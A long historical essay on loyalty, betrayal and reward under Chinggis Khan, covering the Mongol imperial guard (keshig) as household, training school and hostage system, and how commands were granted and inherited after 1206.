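The categories of servant and companion overlapped. Muqali's father gave him and his brother Buqa to Temüjin as servants of his threshold, and told Temüjin to cut their heel tendons if they strayed from it (§137). Muqali nevertheless became one of the khan's closest companions and most powerful generals. *Bo'ol* is usually translated "slave", but the historian Tatyana Skrynnikova found that the sources mostly use it for nobles who had submitted to Temüjin, so "vassal" is often closer.

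### When a follower could leave

The *Secret History* uses the term *tus qan*, "rightful lord", for the man a follower owed service to, usually the head of a noble house. Both men were subject to the *törü*, a body of custom that no khan had made and that bound khans too. It required the lord to protect and reward his people, and the people to obey him. Munkh-Erdene compares the törü to the European idea of natural law. A lord who broke it gave his followers grounds for leaving, although nobody had the authority to decide whether he had.

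The Je'ureyit, whom Temüjin won over with generosity, had to decide whether to leave their lords, the Tayichi'ut, who were Temüjin's relatives and rivals. Jones (2023), in *Mongol loyalty networks*, uses the Je'ureyit's debate to separate the motives behind such a decision. According to Rashid al-Din, they were first frightened by news that Temüjin had boiled seventy enemies in cauldrons. Staying where they were no longer looked safe, so they moved their tents closer to him. Then they hunted with his men, and he gave them more than their share of the game. The Tayichi'ut, by contrast, had been taking their horses and food.

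They did not argue about whether leaving was right until then. Their leader, Ülük, said there was no longer any justice between lords and people among the Tayichi'ut. Maqui Yadana replied that the offence was not serious enough to justify turning against their elder and younger brothers. He lost the argument, and the whole group left together. They later deserted Temüjin too, but came back.

Jones allows that the dialogue may be largely a set piece, but its mixture of fear, gain, group feeling and principle is more believable than a simple choice between loyalty and treason. The same approach casts doubt on the *Secret History*'s complaint that the Tayichi'ut betrayed the boy Temüjin when his father died. Jones points out that Yesügei had never held the title of khan, and that the two previous khans had each passed over their own sons when choosing an heir. The Tayichi'ut were also descended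 from a khan and had sworn no oath to Temüjin, who was nine.

Temüjin gained too many men from other lords to condemn everyone who changed sides. What he punished was narrower.

### Four judgments

Around 1200, after Temüjin had beaten the Tayichi'ut, their chief Tarqutai hid in a forest. Tarqutai had once held the young Temüjin prisoner in a wooden collar. An old Ba'arin servant, Shirgü'etü, and his sons Alaq and Naya'a seized Tarqutai and set off in a cart to deliver him to Temüjin. On the way, Naya'a warned that Temüjin would execute them for laying hands on their rightful lord, and suggested that they let Tarqutai go and offer only their service. They did so, and Temüjin told them he would have killed them if they had brought Tarqutai (§149). Temüjin, by then Chinggis Khan, recalled this in 1206 when he gave Naya'a command of the centre (§220).

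Qadaq, the Kereyit leader, fought for three days in 1203 so that Ong Khan could escape. He told Temüjin that he could not have let anyone capture and kill his rightful lord. Temüjin called him a man worth having as a companion, but sent him to serve a widow's family and gave him no command, so his trust in Qadaq was limited (§185).

In the same year, a groom named Kököchü (not the foundling of that name) deserted his master, Ong Khan's son Senggüm, who had fled into the desert with only Kököchü and Kököchü's wife. When Senggüm dismounted to stalk some wild asses, he left Kököchü holding his horse, and Kököchü rode off with it. Kököchü's wife begged him at least to leave Senggüm his golden cup to drink from. Kököchü threw it down and went to tell Temüjin that he had deserted Senggüm, apparently expecting a reward. Temüjin rewarded the wife and killed Kököchü, asking who could trust such a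 man as a companion (§188).

After the defeat of the Naiman, Jamuqa was living as a bandit in the mountains with five followers, who seized him during a meal of wild sheep and delivered him to Temüjin. Temüjin had all five executed in front of Jamuqa, together with their descendants (§200).

### Why protect an enemy's lord?

A victor who rewards men for handing over their lords gives the followers of every losing lord a reason to betray him. Only the first to do so collects the reward, so each man has to worry that another will act before him, and the lord cannot trust his own followers. If the victor instead executes men who betray their lords, followers have no reward to compete for.

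Punishing men who betrayed their lords protected Temüjin's enemies, however, and executing Jamuqa's men did nothing to reduce what an enemy might offer for Temüjin himself. He gained less directly, because his own men saw that he rewarded service to a lord even when it had been service against him, and that he would not reward them for betraying anyone. He also kept out of his household men who had already betrayed a master. In judging Qadaq, Kököchü and Jamuqa's men, he asks each time whether such people could be anyone's companions. He seems to have treated their conduct as evidence of their character at least as much as he meant to deter others.

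The rule also worked against Temüjin by encouraging enemies to fight as Qadaq had, and Qadaq's three days of fighting let Ong Khan get away. Sparing such men made it easier for them to surrender afterwards, which may have mattered more. In two of the four cases, though, Temüjin gave up very little by killing the people who betrayed their lords, because Senggüm was stranded in a desert and Jamuqa had five men left.

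### Badai, Kishiliq and Ong Khan

The two herdsmen who warned Temüjin in 1203 had also betrayed their master. Badai and Kishiliq looked after the horses of Yeke Cheren, a brother of Altan (not the Tatar captive of the same name). Badai was bringing milk when he heard Yeke Cheren tell his wife that Ong Khan's side would surround Temüjin the next morning. The herdsmen checked the story, took two of the family's horses and rode through the night to warn him (§169). Like Kököchü, they had gone to their master's enemy on his horses, but Temüjin made them freemen and confirmed the honour in 1206 (§219).

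The two judgments are consistent if the rule forbade a follower to capture his lord or abandon him in danger, but allowed him to warn the lord's intended victim. Badai and Kishiliq had neither seized Yeke Cheren nor left him to die, and Yeke Cheren had joined a plot against a man whom his own brother had helped to make khan. In the same paragraph (§219), the khan honoured Sorqan Shira, a servant of the Tayichi'ut who had hidden the escaped Temüjin under a load of wool while their men searched for him (§§85–86).

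The simpler explanation is that Temüjin forgave treachery when it helped him at a moment of weakness. Jamuqa's case supports this. Jamuqa was Ong Khan's ally in 1203, but before the battle he secretly sent Temüjin Ong Khan's battle plan (§170). When Temüjin later captured Jamuqa and offered to renew their friendship, he listed this among Jamuqa's services (§200). The cases don't settle the matter, because every informer Temüjin rewarded had saved him from danger and also had not laid hands on his own lord.

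Temüjin's treatment of Ong Khan is the harder exception to the rule of loyalty, because he had called Ong Khan father and served him for years before destroying him by a trick. After the spring battle, Temüjin sent messages listing his services to Ong Khan and asking what he had done wrong. In the *Secret History*, Ong Khan admits that he has separated himself from the törü, and cuts his finger to swear that he will think no more evil of Temüjin (§178). But Senggüm refused to make peace (§181). That autumn, two of Qasar's men falsely told Ong Khan that Qasar wished to submit. Ong Khan sent back an envoy with blood for an oath and went on feasting, and Temüjin surrounded his camp (§§183–185).

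Ong Khan's attack that spring gave Temüjin good grounds under the törü for leaving him, and arguably for fighting him. It less clearly excused a false offer of submission. The *Secret History* recounts the trick openly, perhaps because its author thought deceiving an enemy was different from betraying a lord. Ong Khan died while fleeing, so Temüjin never had to decide what to do with a captured patron.

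### Principle or propaganda?

Nobody wrote down at the time what Temüjin said over Kököchü or Jamuqa's men, so the speeches are at least partly the work of a later author writing for the ruling family. That family had an interest in a story in which servants who lay hands on their lords always die. If Atwood's date of 1252 is right, the author was also writing just after Möngke, who had sworn allegiance to Ögedei's son Güyük, took the throne from Güyük's family. His court could use both parts of the doctrine, that subjects owed their lord absolute loyalty but that a lord who broke the törü had no claim on them.

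Some details in the *Secret History* seem to have been changed to make Temüjin's opponents look guiltier. The *Secret History*, Rashid al-Din and the *Yuan shi* all report that Altan, Quchar and Daritai ignored the order of 1202 against stopping for plunder. Jones notes that only the *Secret History* has them issue the order jointly with Temüjin, so in its version they broke their own word. It also has Sacha admit that he broke his oath and accept his execution (§136). At a feast before Temüjin's quarrel with Sacha, Temüjin's steward had served a junior wife of Sacha's father before a senior one. Jones suggests that Sacha's family saw themselves as defending the customs of seniority, and that Temüjin may have provoked them on purpose.

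Foreign reports are even less reliable on this subject. Het'um, an Armenian general writing in the early fourteenth century, says that Chinggis Khan tested the heads of seven peoples by ordering each to behead his own son, and that they all obeyed. Jones thinks such stories of perfect obedience came partly from the Mongols' efforts to appear united.

On the other side, Rounded Globe's essay *Voices from the Twelfth-Century Steppe* quotes the anthropologists Caroline Humphrey and Altanhuu Hürelbaatar, who hold that the *Secret History* "was intended as history", told in an epic style, though its author could have believed the story and still improved it. Better evidence comes from the *Shengwu qinzheng lu*, which also says that Shirgü'etü captured Tarqutai, released him on the way and joined Temüjin with his two sons, but leaves out Naya'a's reasoning and Temüjin's reply. The *Secret History*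 also includes Badai and Kishiliq, Jamuqa's leak and the trick played on Ong Khan, which someone inventing a perfect rule of loyalty had reason to leave out.

Temüjin probably punished men who sold their lords, at least when he had nothing to gain from them, but the *Secret History* presents this as a more consistent principle than it was. Accounts of Jamuqa's death also differ widely. In the *Secret History*, Jamuqa refuses Temüjin's renewed friendship and asks to die without bloodshed, and Temüjin reluctantly agrees (§201). In Rashid al-Din's account, Temüjin hands him over to his nephew Alchidai, who has him cut to pieces.

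### Loyalty after 1206

Jones finds that before the empire, people owed political loyalty to a rightful lord, to the törü and sometimes to a khan. Under the empire, they also owed it to the memory and orders of dead khans, the regent who governed between reigns, the quriltai, the senior prince of the family and the lord or lady of their own appanage. While there was only one accepted khan, nobody could take his people to a rival as the Je'ureyit had done, so loyalty mostly came to mean how fully a man complied.

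These loyalties could conflict even under an accepted khan. Ögedei transferred two thousands of Suldus troops from Tolui's family to his own son Köten. Möngke and his relatives protested that Chinggis Khan had given them those troops in writing. Möngke's mother, Sorqaqtani, settled the dispute by saying that they and the army belonged to the reigning khan. Yet when Ögedei ordered her to marry his son Güyük, she refused, and Rashid al-Din praises her for both decisions.

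After Güyük's death the disagreement became violent. Möngke's supporters based his claim on a meeting that Batu, the senior prince, had held in his lands in the west. Güyük's family answered that a valid quriltai had to meet in Mongolia, and that Möngke had sworn in writing to keep the throne in Ögedei's line. Jones concludes that the new institutions strengthened the empire while they worked together, but later gave ambitious men ways to build competing networks of loyalty.

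The ban on laying hands on one's lord outlived the companions and came to protect Chinggis Khan's descendants. In 1295 a group of commanders in Iran deposed and killed the Mongol ruler Geikhatu, claiming that he had not followed the laws of Chinggis Khan. Geikhatu's nephew Ghazan, who soon took the throne, replied that the same laws forbade men outside the family to execute one of its khans.

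## The imperial guard as household, school and hostage system

Bo'orchu had joined Chinggis Khan by choice. By 1206 the khan had 95 units of a thousand to govern, and he couldn't expect the same loyalty from every commander, least of all those who camped weeks away. So he made the commanders send him their sons, who guarded his tent, served his food and watched how he ran a war. The sons were also hostages, since a father who thought of disobeying had to consider what the khan might do to his son.

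The Mongols called this guard the *keshig*. Poghosyan, in *Keshig in Caucasus*, lists two rival explanations of the word. One is that it meant a "near, beloved and dear slave" of the ruler, and the other, Atwood's, is that it comes from a Turkic word for "shift". Atwood's seems more likely because the guards served in turns.

### From 150 men to ten thousand

In the spring of 1204 Temüjin chose 80 night guards and 70 day guards from the able and good-looking sons of commanders and ordinary free men. He also told his follower Arqai Qasar to pick a thousand warriors, who would fight in front of him in battle and otherwise serve as day guards (§191). Temüjin had destroyed Ong Khan the previous autumn by surprising his camp, so he knew the danger of a surprise attack. He may also have copied the idea from Ong Khan, who had a thousand bodyguards.

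At the quriltai of 1206 Chinggis Khan enlarged the guard to a tümen, or 10,000 men. He had already raised the night guards to 800 and now made them 1,000. He increased the quiverbearers, archers who attended him by day, from 400 to 1,000. The day guards became eight units of a thousand, one of them Arqai's picked warriors (§§224–226). Some of the new commanders were relatives of powerful men outside the guard. Buqa was Muqali's brother, and Ögele was a kinsman of Bo'orchu.

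The guard numbered ten thousand, as many people as the khan gave to his mother and youngest brother together, whose joint share was the largest in the family. Kaziev (2023), in *Alans in Military-Administrative Structures of Great Mongol Empire in 1258—1291*, reports the view that one purpose of the guard was to give the khan a force to match those of the princes.

Rashid al-Din's list of the army in 1227 has no guard of ten thousand, only the khan's own thousand and two units of guards. Most guards may still have counted towards their fathers' units, which would help to explain why those units ran short. Alternatively, the *Secret History* may describe a later guard. It gives Ögedei's guards nearly the same rules as his father's (§278), and an author writing in 1252 would have known the guard of that time best. The figures of 80 and 70 are unusual enough to be genuine memories, while ten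 thousand looks more like a target.

### Who had to send a son

The officers of the army supplied the recruits, and each son brought a younger brother and some companions with him (§224). If every commander in the 95 thousands had sent one son, the numbers would have been these:

| Father | Companions | People per family | Commanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander of a thousand | 10 | 12 | 95 | 1,140 |
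| Commander of a hundred | 5 | 7 | 950 | 6,650 |
| Leader of ten | 3 | 5 | 9,500 | 47,500 |
| All | | | 10,545 | 55,290 |

Commanders of a thousand and of a hundred would have filled 7,790 of the 10,000 places. The remaining 2,210 were enough for about 440 families from among the 9,500 leaders of ten and all the ordinary herders. Herders' sons could join on the same terms as the sons of leaders of ten. If Juvaini is right that a commander of a thousand also led one of its hundreds, the two upper ranks would have sent 7,125, only slightly fewer.

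The companions may not have counted as guards. One son from every commander of a thousand, a hundred and ten would make 10,545 guards, close to a tümen of 10,000. But the khan's camp would also have had to feed nearly 45,000 brothers and companions, in an army of about 95,000. He must have turned away most sons of leaders of ten, and the requirement that recruits be able and good-looking gave him a reason to. Commanders of a thousand were therefore obliged to send a son, while a place in the guard was a privilege for the family of a leader of ten.

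Each recruit's home unit had to supply his horses and equipment, regardless of what he already owned. A commander who kept a recruit back committed an offence. The khan sent any recruit who shirked far away, out of his sight, and another man took the recruit's place.

### Three days in twelve

The guards formed four companies, and each served for three days and nights at a time (§227). Under the Yuan dynasty, according to the *Yuan shi*, the turns followed the twelve-animal cycle used to name days, so each company always served on days named for the same three animals. If the companies were equal, about 2,500 people were on duty at once, including 250 night guards.

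Before sunset, the quiverbearers handed their quivers to the night guards, the stewards handed over the bowls and dishes, and they and the day guards went out to sleep near the horses. They returned the next morning after the khan had eaten his soup (§229).

The night guards lay around the tent and watched its door. They arrested anyone who walked in front of it or behind it after dark and questioned him in the morning. They had orders to split the head of anyone who tried to get in. A messenger with urgent news had to report to them first and then speak from the back of the tent with them beside him. Anyone who asked how many night guards there were lost his clothes and the horse he had ridden that day, with its saddle and bridle. The guards once arrested Eljigidei, whom the khan trusted, for walking past them in the evening.

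A guard who missed his turn received three strokes of the rod, and seven if he missed a second. The third time, unless he was ill or had his commander's leave, he received 37 strokes and the khan banished him. The company commanders had to announce this rule at every change of turn and were at fault if they forgot.

The same commanders could not beat a guard on their own authority. They had to report him to the khan, who decided whether to beat or behead him. A commander who beat a guard with a rod or his fists without permission was to be beaten the same way (§227). This restriction was unusual, since officers elsewhere in the army had severe powers over their men, and it made it hard for any officer of the guard to gain a personal hold on the young men under him.

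### Running the household

The guard grew out of Temüjin's household staff of the 1180s, which included archers, cooks and shepherds. The night guards, who had the most responsible jobs, supervised the maids, camel herders and cowherds, and looked after the tents, carts, standards, drums and spears. They also controlled the food and drink. Quiverbearers needed their permission to serve a meal and had to serve them first (§232). This last rule may have been a precaution as well as a courtesy, since the khan's father had died of poison.

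The night guards helped choose campsites and gave out cloth with the chamberlains. They issued bows, quivers and breastplates, and some of them sat with Shigi Qutuqu when he heard lawsuits (§234). The detail about lawsuits probably dates from the 1230s, if Atwood is right about when Shigi Qutuqu became a judge. The night guards went to war only when the khan did (§233), and half of them stayed with the carts when he hunted.

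Because the court moved with its herds, housekeeping of this kind was a large part of governing. The later Mongol court in Iran had many of the same posts, and the Encyclopaedia Iranica describes how some of them had grown. The camp-master pitched the khan's tents and also allotted pastures to the royal camps. The food taster had come to oversee supplies in general. Another officer was in charge of lost property.

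### Learning beside the khan

Chinggis Khan ordered that no one stop a man who wanted to come and learn at his side (§224). No source describes lessons. The guards presumably learned by being there when envoys arrived and commanders reported, and by running errands. In Globeistan's *How to govern like a Mongol*, the historians Paul Buell and Judith Kolbas call the guard a "school of national assimilation", because its members came from conquered countries as well as from Mongolia.

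Many guardsmen later commanded armies. Poghosyan traces the careers of several in the Caucasus. Sübe'etei, who raided the region in the early 1220s, had served for years among the khan's picked warriors. Chormaqan, who conquered it in the 1230s, had been a quiverbearer to both Chinggis Khan and Ögedei. His successor, Baiju, appears in an Armenian history as "Bachu-ghurchi", Bachu the quiverbearer. According to Juvaini, another quiverbearer had the job of arresting Eljigidei under Möngke. This was probably the same Eljigidei who had once walked past the night guards.

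The list doesn't prove that the guard made good generals, because sons of commanders were likely to receive commands wherever they grew up, and nobody recorded the guards who turned out badly. But the khan certainly got to know the candidates, and he might have watched a man for ten years before having to send him a thousand miles away with an army.

Older steppe guards had often been recruited differently. *Seeking Loyalty*, Lee's dissertation on guards from the sixth century to the fourteenth, finds that many successful steppe rulers recruited slaves and foreigners, who had no tribe or local interest behind them, and bound them to the ruler by bringing them up. Chinggis Khan did this with a few men such as Güchü and Kököchü, foundlings raised by his mother. But under the rules of 1206 he recruited the best-connected young men in the country, together with companions from home. Their connections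 made them less dependent on the khan but also useful to him as hostages.

### Sons as hostages

The evidence that Chinggis Khan's guards were hostages comes mainly from a word and from what other peoples thought was happening to them. The *Secret History* never calls the guards hostages.

Chinese officials wrote the Mongol term *turqaq* (plural *turqa'ut*), "day guard", as *tuluhua*. The *Yuan shi* explains that the Mongols sometimes took the sons and younger brothers of lords and officers to form a "hostage army", or tuluhua army. In 1263 Kublai ordered his commanders in China to send sons or younger brothers to court as tuluhua, and said that he was following Chinggis Khan's rule. A commander of a tümen had to send one hostage, with ten horses, two teams of oxen and four farm workers, and the hostage brought his wife and children. Poghosyan dates the entry of many Chinese into the guard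 to reforms of 1263.

The *Secret History* uses turqaq for something close to a hostage. In its account, after the Mongols took the Jin capital near modern Beijing, the Jin emperor submitted and sent his son with a hundred companions to serve Chinggis Khan as a turqaq (§253). The story is doubtful as history, because the Jin went on fighting until 1234 and the text gives the emperor the name of the dynasty's founder, who died in 1123. It is better evidence of what a Mongol author thought a defeated king should do. In 1241 the king of Korea did send a young man to the Mongol court as tuluhua, with ten sons of noble families. The young man was a distant relative whom the king had passed off as his own son.

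The Korean king's trick points to a weakness in any hostage system, which works only if the father cares about the son. Touman, the Xiongnu ruler, attacked the Yuezhi while they held his heir. Chinggis Khan required a younger brother to come too, which made it a little harder for a family to send only a son it could spare.

The clearest evidence comes from Armenian and Georgian sources. After the Armenian and Georgian revolt of 1259–61 failed, according to the chronicler Mkhitar Ayrivanetsi, the Mongols took the two peoples' princes and young nobles to the camp as hostages and called them *k'esik'tank'*, an Armenian form of the Mongol word for guards. Another Armenian, Grigor of Akner, presents their selection as a compliment, saying that Hülegü, Möngke's brother and the first Mongol ruler of Iran, admired the bravery of Armenian and Georgian troops and chose the handsome young sons of their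 princes to guard his door with sword and bow. A Georgian chronicle lists the posts they received, including sword-bearer, parasol-bearer, doorkeeper and keeper of the khan's clothes and shoes. Poghosyan reads the chronicle as showing that Georgian nobles felt humiliated by work that Mongols considered an honour.

Hülegü wanted handsome recruits, just as Temüjin had in 1204, so the Mongols probably thought they were offering these men the same honour as their own nobles' sons. For Mongol families the threat may have remained in the background. The *Secret History* mentions no guard who died because his father had disobeyed. But the khan executed the men who had betrayed Jamuqa together with their descendants, and a commander would have remembered that.

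### Why a guard outranked a commander

Chinggis Khan ranked his guards above the commanders of thousands outside the guard, and the guards' attendants above the commanders of hundreds and tens. If an outside commander treated a guard as his equal and quarrelled with him, the khan would punish the commander (§228).

The ban on changing units had given commanders great power over their households, but the guard gave a few households a way to reach the khan without going through their commander. If a leader of ten got his son into the guard, the father still took orders from the commanders of his hundred and his thousand, but the son now ranked above both and might speak to the khan during a turn on duty. A commander of a thousand who robbed the family could no longer be sure that the khan wouldn't hear of it.

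The rule also protected guards whom the khan sent out with orders. A young guard who arrived alone at a powerful commander's camp held a rank the commander had to respect, which makes Juvaini's claim that one horseman could punish a great general easier to believe. Hope (2016), in *Power, Politics, and Tradition in the Mongol Empire*, argues that Chinggis Khan overturned an aristocracy of birth and made devotion to himself the main source of status, and his ranking of the guards is one of the clearest examples.

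But the change was limited because most places in the guard went to the sons of the two upper ranks. A commander of a thousand sent a son, some horses and a dozen or so young people to the court, and in return his family had a representative there. Families with nobody in the guard had the most to fear from it.

### From guard to government

Two of Chinggis Khan's successors, Möngke and Kublai, governed partly through their guards. In a 1986 article on Möngke's guard, the historian Thomas Allsen found that the leading figures of Möngke's central government came from his household and continued to serve in it. One was Bulghai, a Kereyit Christian who ran the secretariat when the friar William of Rubruck visited the court in 1254. The historian Hsiao Ch'i-ch'ing, in his book on the Yuan army, called the early guard an embryonic administration. A khan could set up such a government quickly because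 he already had scribes, storekeepers and messengers around him. Its weakness was that a man's influence depended more on access to the khan than on any defined office.

Kublai kept the old guard but built another beside it. In 1260, 6,500 recruits arrived in the capital to replace his guards, who had left to fight his brother Ariq Böke, a rival claimant to the throne. According to Kaziev, these recruits did not stay, but Kublai kept the idea and from 1262 filled a new palace guard with soldiers from households on the military registers. He reorganized it into two wings in 1264. Kaziev, citing Hsiao, counts twelve such guards by Kublai's death in 1294 and 34 by the end of the dynasty in 1368. Their men garrisoned the capitals, put down revolts, built fortresses and farmed. From 1291 the state paid for all their upkeep, whereas in 1206 a recruit's own thousand had supplied his horses.

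The Alans, a people from the northern Caucasus, served in both bodies. In 1272 the government first appointed an overseer for the Alans' picked warriors. It later recruited more than 3,000 men from registered households for an Alan guard, then added 700 from the reserve of the old keshig.

The old guard stayed small, aristocratic and close to the emperor, and its posts passed from father to son. According to the *Yuan shi*, Chinggis Khan granted permanent command of the four companies to the families of his companions Bo'orchu, Muqali, Boroqul and Chila'un. The *Secret History* names four other men as commanders (§227), of whom only Muqali's brother Buqa clearly came from one of these families. The hereditary arrangement probably developed later, and the families had good reason to credit it to Chinggis. It was in force under Kublai, who put Muqali's descendant Antong at the head of a company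 at the age of thirteen, with a seat above all the officials, and made him chief minister a few years later.

Charles Melville's study of Iran found that the royal household and its guard lasted there under rulers who had become Muslims, and that younger members of Iranian noble families served in it. Luc Kwanten had thought the guard survived only in China. Hereditary service had more serious effects in Iran. Hope's *The Pillars of State* (2017) finds that families from the khans' guards passed on armies and property as well as offices, and by the early fourteenth century court historians were complaining that commanders of non-royal birth dominated the country. One of Hope's examples is Qonchaqbal, who was a guard of Hülegü's son Abaqa and the son of a man who had led a thousand in Hülegü's army. Service at court had originally given Chinggis Khan a hold over families with soldiers of their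 own, but families that kept both troops and court positions for generations gained power over the khan.

Atwood argued in 2006 that the *ulus* emirs, the four leading commanders in several of the later khanates, developed from the heads of the guard's four companies. Schamiloglu's *The Origin of the Ulus Emirs, Revisited* rejects this, and his work on the Golden Horde, the Mongol state on the Volga, emphasizes the tribes that the commanders led. The Iranian families Hope studied give Atwood some support. But the two explanations can overlap, since a guard officer whose family had led the same households for a century could have become what later writers called a tribal chief.

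### Why it rarely made rulers

The Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, put Claudius on the throne in 41 CE. In 193 it murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold his place to the highest bidder. *To Protect, Serve, and Sell Out* (Hoyle 2011), an undergraduate essay comparing the Praetorian and Mongol guards, describes the Mongols as "exclusively loyal" to their khan. That is too strong for the whole period, but no guard killed or installed a khan under Chinggis Khan, Ögedei, Güyük or Möngke.

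The guards of those years had little power to sell the throne, because only the ruling family could supply a khan and its princes had armies and guards of their own. Bechtel describes rule in the empire after 1227 as collective sovereignty, which the anthropologist David Sneath defines as "a common project of the ruling house". When Ögedei became khan in 1229, his brothers Chaghadai and Tolui handed him their father's ten thousand guards (§269). Roman law had no comparable rule about who could be emperor, so a few thousand soldiers in the capital could choose one before the distant legions heard of it.

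The way Chinggis Khan organized the guard must also have helped keep it loyal. Rome's Praetorians were long-serving soldiers who lived in one camp under one or two prefects, whereas the Mongol guards came on duty a quarter at a time, under officers who couldn't punish them. Most also had a better prospect than a bribe, because a good guard could expect a command. Their fathers were scattered across the army, and a guard who joined a plot endangered his father just as a rebellious father endangered his son.

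In these decades the guards mostly protected the khan from his relatives and rivals. They closed around Chinggis Khan when the brothers of the shaman Teb Tenggeri crowded in on him (§245). In 1251, according to Juvaini, one of Möngke's falconers was looking for a lost animal when he found carts full of weapons that some of Möngke's cousins were bringing to his enthronement feast. Sometimes the khan was a danger to his own guards. Ögedei confessed that he had secretly killed Doqolqu, one of the four company heads of 1206, out of private spite (§281).

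In fourteenth-century China, however, guard commanders and soldiers took part in coups. In 1323 conspirators used soldiers of the Alan guard to murder the emperor Shidebala and his chief minister, a descendant of Muqali. In 1328 El Temür, a general of Kipchak descent from the western steppe, seized the capital and enthroned his own candidate, who was still a descendant of Chinggis Khan. The Alan and Kipchak regiments both belonged to the newer, regular guards. Each consisted largely of one people, and El Temür's father and grandfather had commanded the Kipchaks before him.

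## Promotion by merit and inherited command

Many of Chinggis Khan's commanders of 1206 owed their posts to long personal service, marriage or an upbringing in his household, although ability did carry a few men a very long way. His generals included a man who had once shot the khan's war horse and another from a smith's family, and popular histories often present such men as proof that talent alone decided who commanded. He promised many of the posts of 1206 to the commanders' descendants almost as soon as he assigned them. Command was still being inherited under the Yuan, and in 1328 El Temür seized the capital with a regiment he had inherited.

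### Seven careers

Jebe fought for the Tayichi'ut against Temüjin around 1201. After the battle Temüjin asked who had shot the arrow that broke his horse's neck, and Jebe admitted it. Temüjin remarked that a beaten enemy usually hides what he has done, took him as a companion and named him Jebe, after a kind of weapon (§147). In Rashid al-Din's account, which Jones includes in a table of favours granted by khans, Temüjin made him a commander of ten. Rashid al-Din says he later rose to command a hundred, a thousand and a tümen. This progression may be a little too neat, since Temüjin only divided his army into tens in 1204. But Jebe did command a thousand by 1206, and in 1218 he destroyed Güchülük, the Naiman prince who had made himself ruler of a Central Asian kingdom. He later gave the khan a thousand white-mouthed horses like the one he had shot. He had come to Temüjin as a defeated enemy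 with no following, so his is the clearest case of promotion for ability.

Jelme came from the Uriangqat, a forest people. According to the *Secret History*, his father walked down from the mountain Burqan Qaldun with a smith's bellows on his back and gave the boy to Temüjin to saddle his horse and open his door (§97). When an arrow hit Temüjin in the neck around 1201, Jelme sucked the blood from the wound, then stripped and crept into the enemy camp to find him a drink (§145). Sübe'etei joined in the 1180s and promised to hoard and guard his lord's goods (§124). The *Secret History* calls him Jelme's younger brother, but the *Yuan shi* gives him a different father, so he may have been a cousin. Sübe'etei later fought the Jin, the Russians and the Hungarians, and was still campaigning in the 1240s.

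The two highest commands went to Muqali and Bo'orchu, who came from more comfortable families. Muqali's father had given him to Temüjin as a threshold servant, but his grandfather was known as Telegetü *Bayan*, "the Rich" (§137). Bo'orchu's father, Naqu, was also called *Bayan*. Both men had served Temüjin closely for years before 1206.

Skrynnikova, in *Chinggis Khan's distribution of posts to his comrades-in-arms*, argues that "shepherd" and "carpenter", the words used for the commanders Degei and Güchügür, were court titles rather than signs of humble status. On her reading, Degei was in charge of the khan's flocks, as other men ran his kitchens or stables. De Rachewiltz similarly thinks that Güchügür was called a carpenter because he managed the tent-carts. Rashid al-Din tells of two orphaned brothers, Daga and Güchügür, who are probably the same men. They left the Tayichi'ut with their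 mother, Baidu *Khatun* ("the lady Baidu"). Chinggis Khan made Daga a groom, gave Güchügür a unit and some mares, and made their mother a freewoman who served his kumis, the fermented milk that Mongols drank at feasts.

Skrynnikova is probably right that neither man was an ordinary herder by 1206. But they had no people of their own and depended on the khan for their households (§§222–223). Jürchedei, who had led the Uru'ut before he served Temüjin, depended on the khan far less.

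### The rewards of 1206

At the quriltai Chinggis Khan addressed his followers one by one, recalled what each had done for him and announced a reward. Everyone present could therefore hear what kind of conduct he rewarded.

| Person | Service he recalled | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mönglik, an old family retainer (§204) | Stopped him in 1203 from riding to a betrothal feast that was a trap | An honoured seat, regular gifts and a say in council |
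| Bo'orchu (§205) | Helped recover the stolen horses; held a felt cloak over him through a night of rain | The tümen of the right, a seat above the others, pardon for nine crimes |
| Muqali (§206) | Foretold that he would rule; gave him honest advice | The tümen of the left, a high seat, the title "prince of state" |
| Qorchi (§207) | Prophesied his rise | A tümen, and thirty wives of his own choice |
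| Jelme (§211) | Had served at his door since boyhood | Pardon for nine crimes |
| Boroqul, a foundling (§214) | Saved the wounded Ögedei in 1203; his wife, Altani, saved Tolui | Pardon for nine crimes |
| Quyildar, by then dead (§217) | Offered to lead the attack in 1203 | A hereditary allowance for his orphaned family |
| Sorqan Shira (§219) | Hid him from the Tayichi'ut | Merkit pasture on the Selenge, freeman status, pardon for nine crimes |

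Bo'orchu and Muqali had urged the khan to do what was right and held him back from what was wrong. Most of the services in the table were acts of devotion rather than victories, often performed years earlier when Temüjin was weak and had little to offer. "Merit" in 1206 meant mainly proven loyalty. Chinggis Khan also honoured fighting, most clearly when he praised Qubilai, Jelme, Jebe and Sübe'etei as men he could send anywhere to break rocks for him (§209). This Qubilai, a Barulas companion of the 1180s and not the later emperor, received general charge of military affairs. Loyal men may also have been good officers, since the khan had watched some of them in camp and battle for twenty years, but he gave Qorchi command of a tümen as a reward for a prophecy.

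Several of these gifts required the khan to give up almost nothing. A high seat at a feast took no herds or people, and freeman status gave a family no power over anyone else. Because he could grant such honours as well as commands, he could reward an old servant without putting a thousand households under a poor officer, though he also gave most of the men in the table command of a thousand.

The pardon for nine crimes was probably a promise of great leniency rather than an exact allowance. *Legends by the Numbers*, a study of figures in the *Secret History*, includes the "four hounds" and the four companions among its suspect numbers. Nine also had ceremonial value, and Jones's tables include gifts to khans in nines and in nine times nine. The *Secret History* never shows anyone using up his nine pardoned crimes.

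When Qorchi went to collect the thirty wives granted to him as a reward, the Tumat, a forest people who had already submitted, seized him and revolted. Chinggis Khan sent Boroqul against them, but Tumat scouts killed Boroqul (§§240–241). Rashid al-Din adds that the khan then took care of Boroqul's sons.

### Who was left out

Bedü'ün, of the Dörben people, had joined Temüjin in the 1180s along with Degei and Sübe'etei, so his long service gave him as strong a claim as theirs. Chinggis Khan nevertheless refused him a thousand of his own because Bedü'ün was stubborn. Instead, he put him in joint command with Qubilai, told the two to consult each other, and said he would see afterwards how Bedü'ün behaved (§209).

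Chinggis Khan judges a famous warrior by a similar standard in a saying that Rashid al-Din attributes to him. Nobody could match this man's endurance, but because he never felt hunger or exhaustion, he assumed that his soldiers didn't either, which made him unfit to lead. By this standard, bravery was not enough, and an officer also had to know how much his men could bear. The saying may have been polished, since it comes from a collection that later Mongols treasured.

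Marriage into Chinggis Khan's family could give a man a much larger command than the usual thousand. The historian Broadbridge finds that the most prominent vassal sons-in-law led between 2,000 and 5,000 men. Eight men in the list of 1206 bear the title güregen (son-in-law), and together they hold 15 of the 95 thousands. Alaqush of the Önggüt alone had five, as many as Bo'orchu, Jebe, Sübe'etei, Jelme and Muqali had together in that list.

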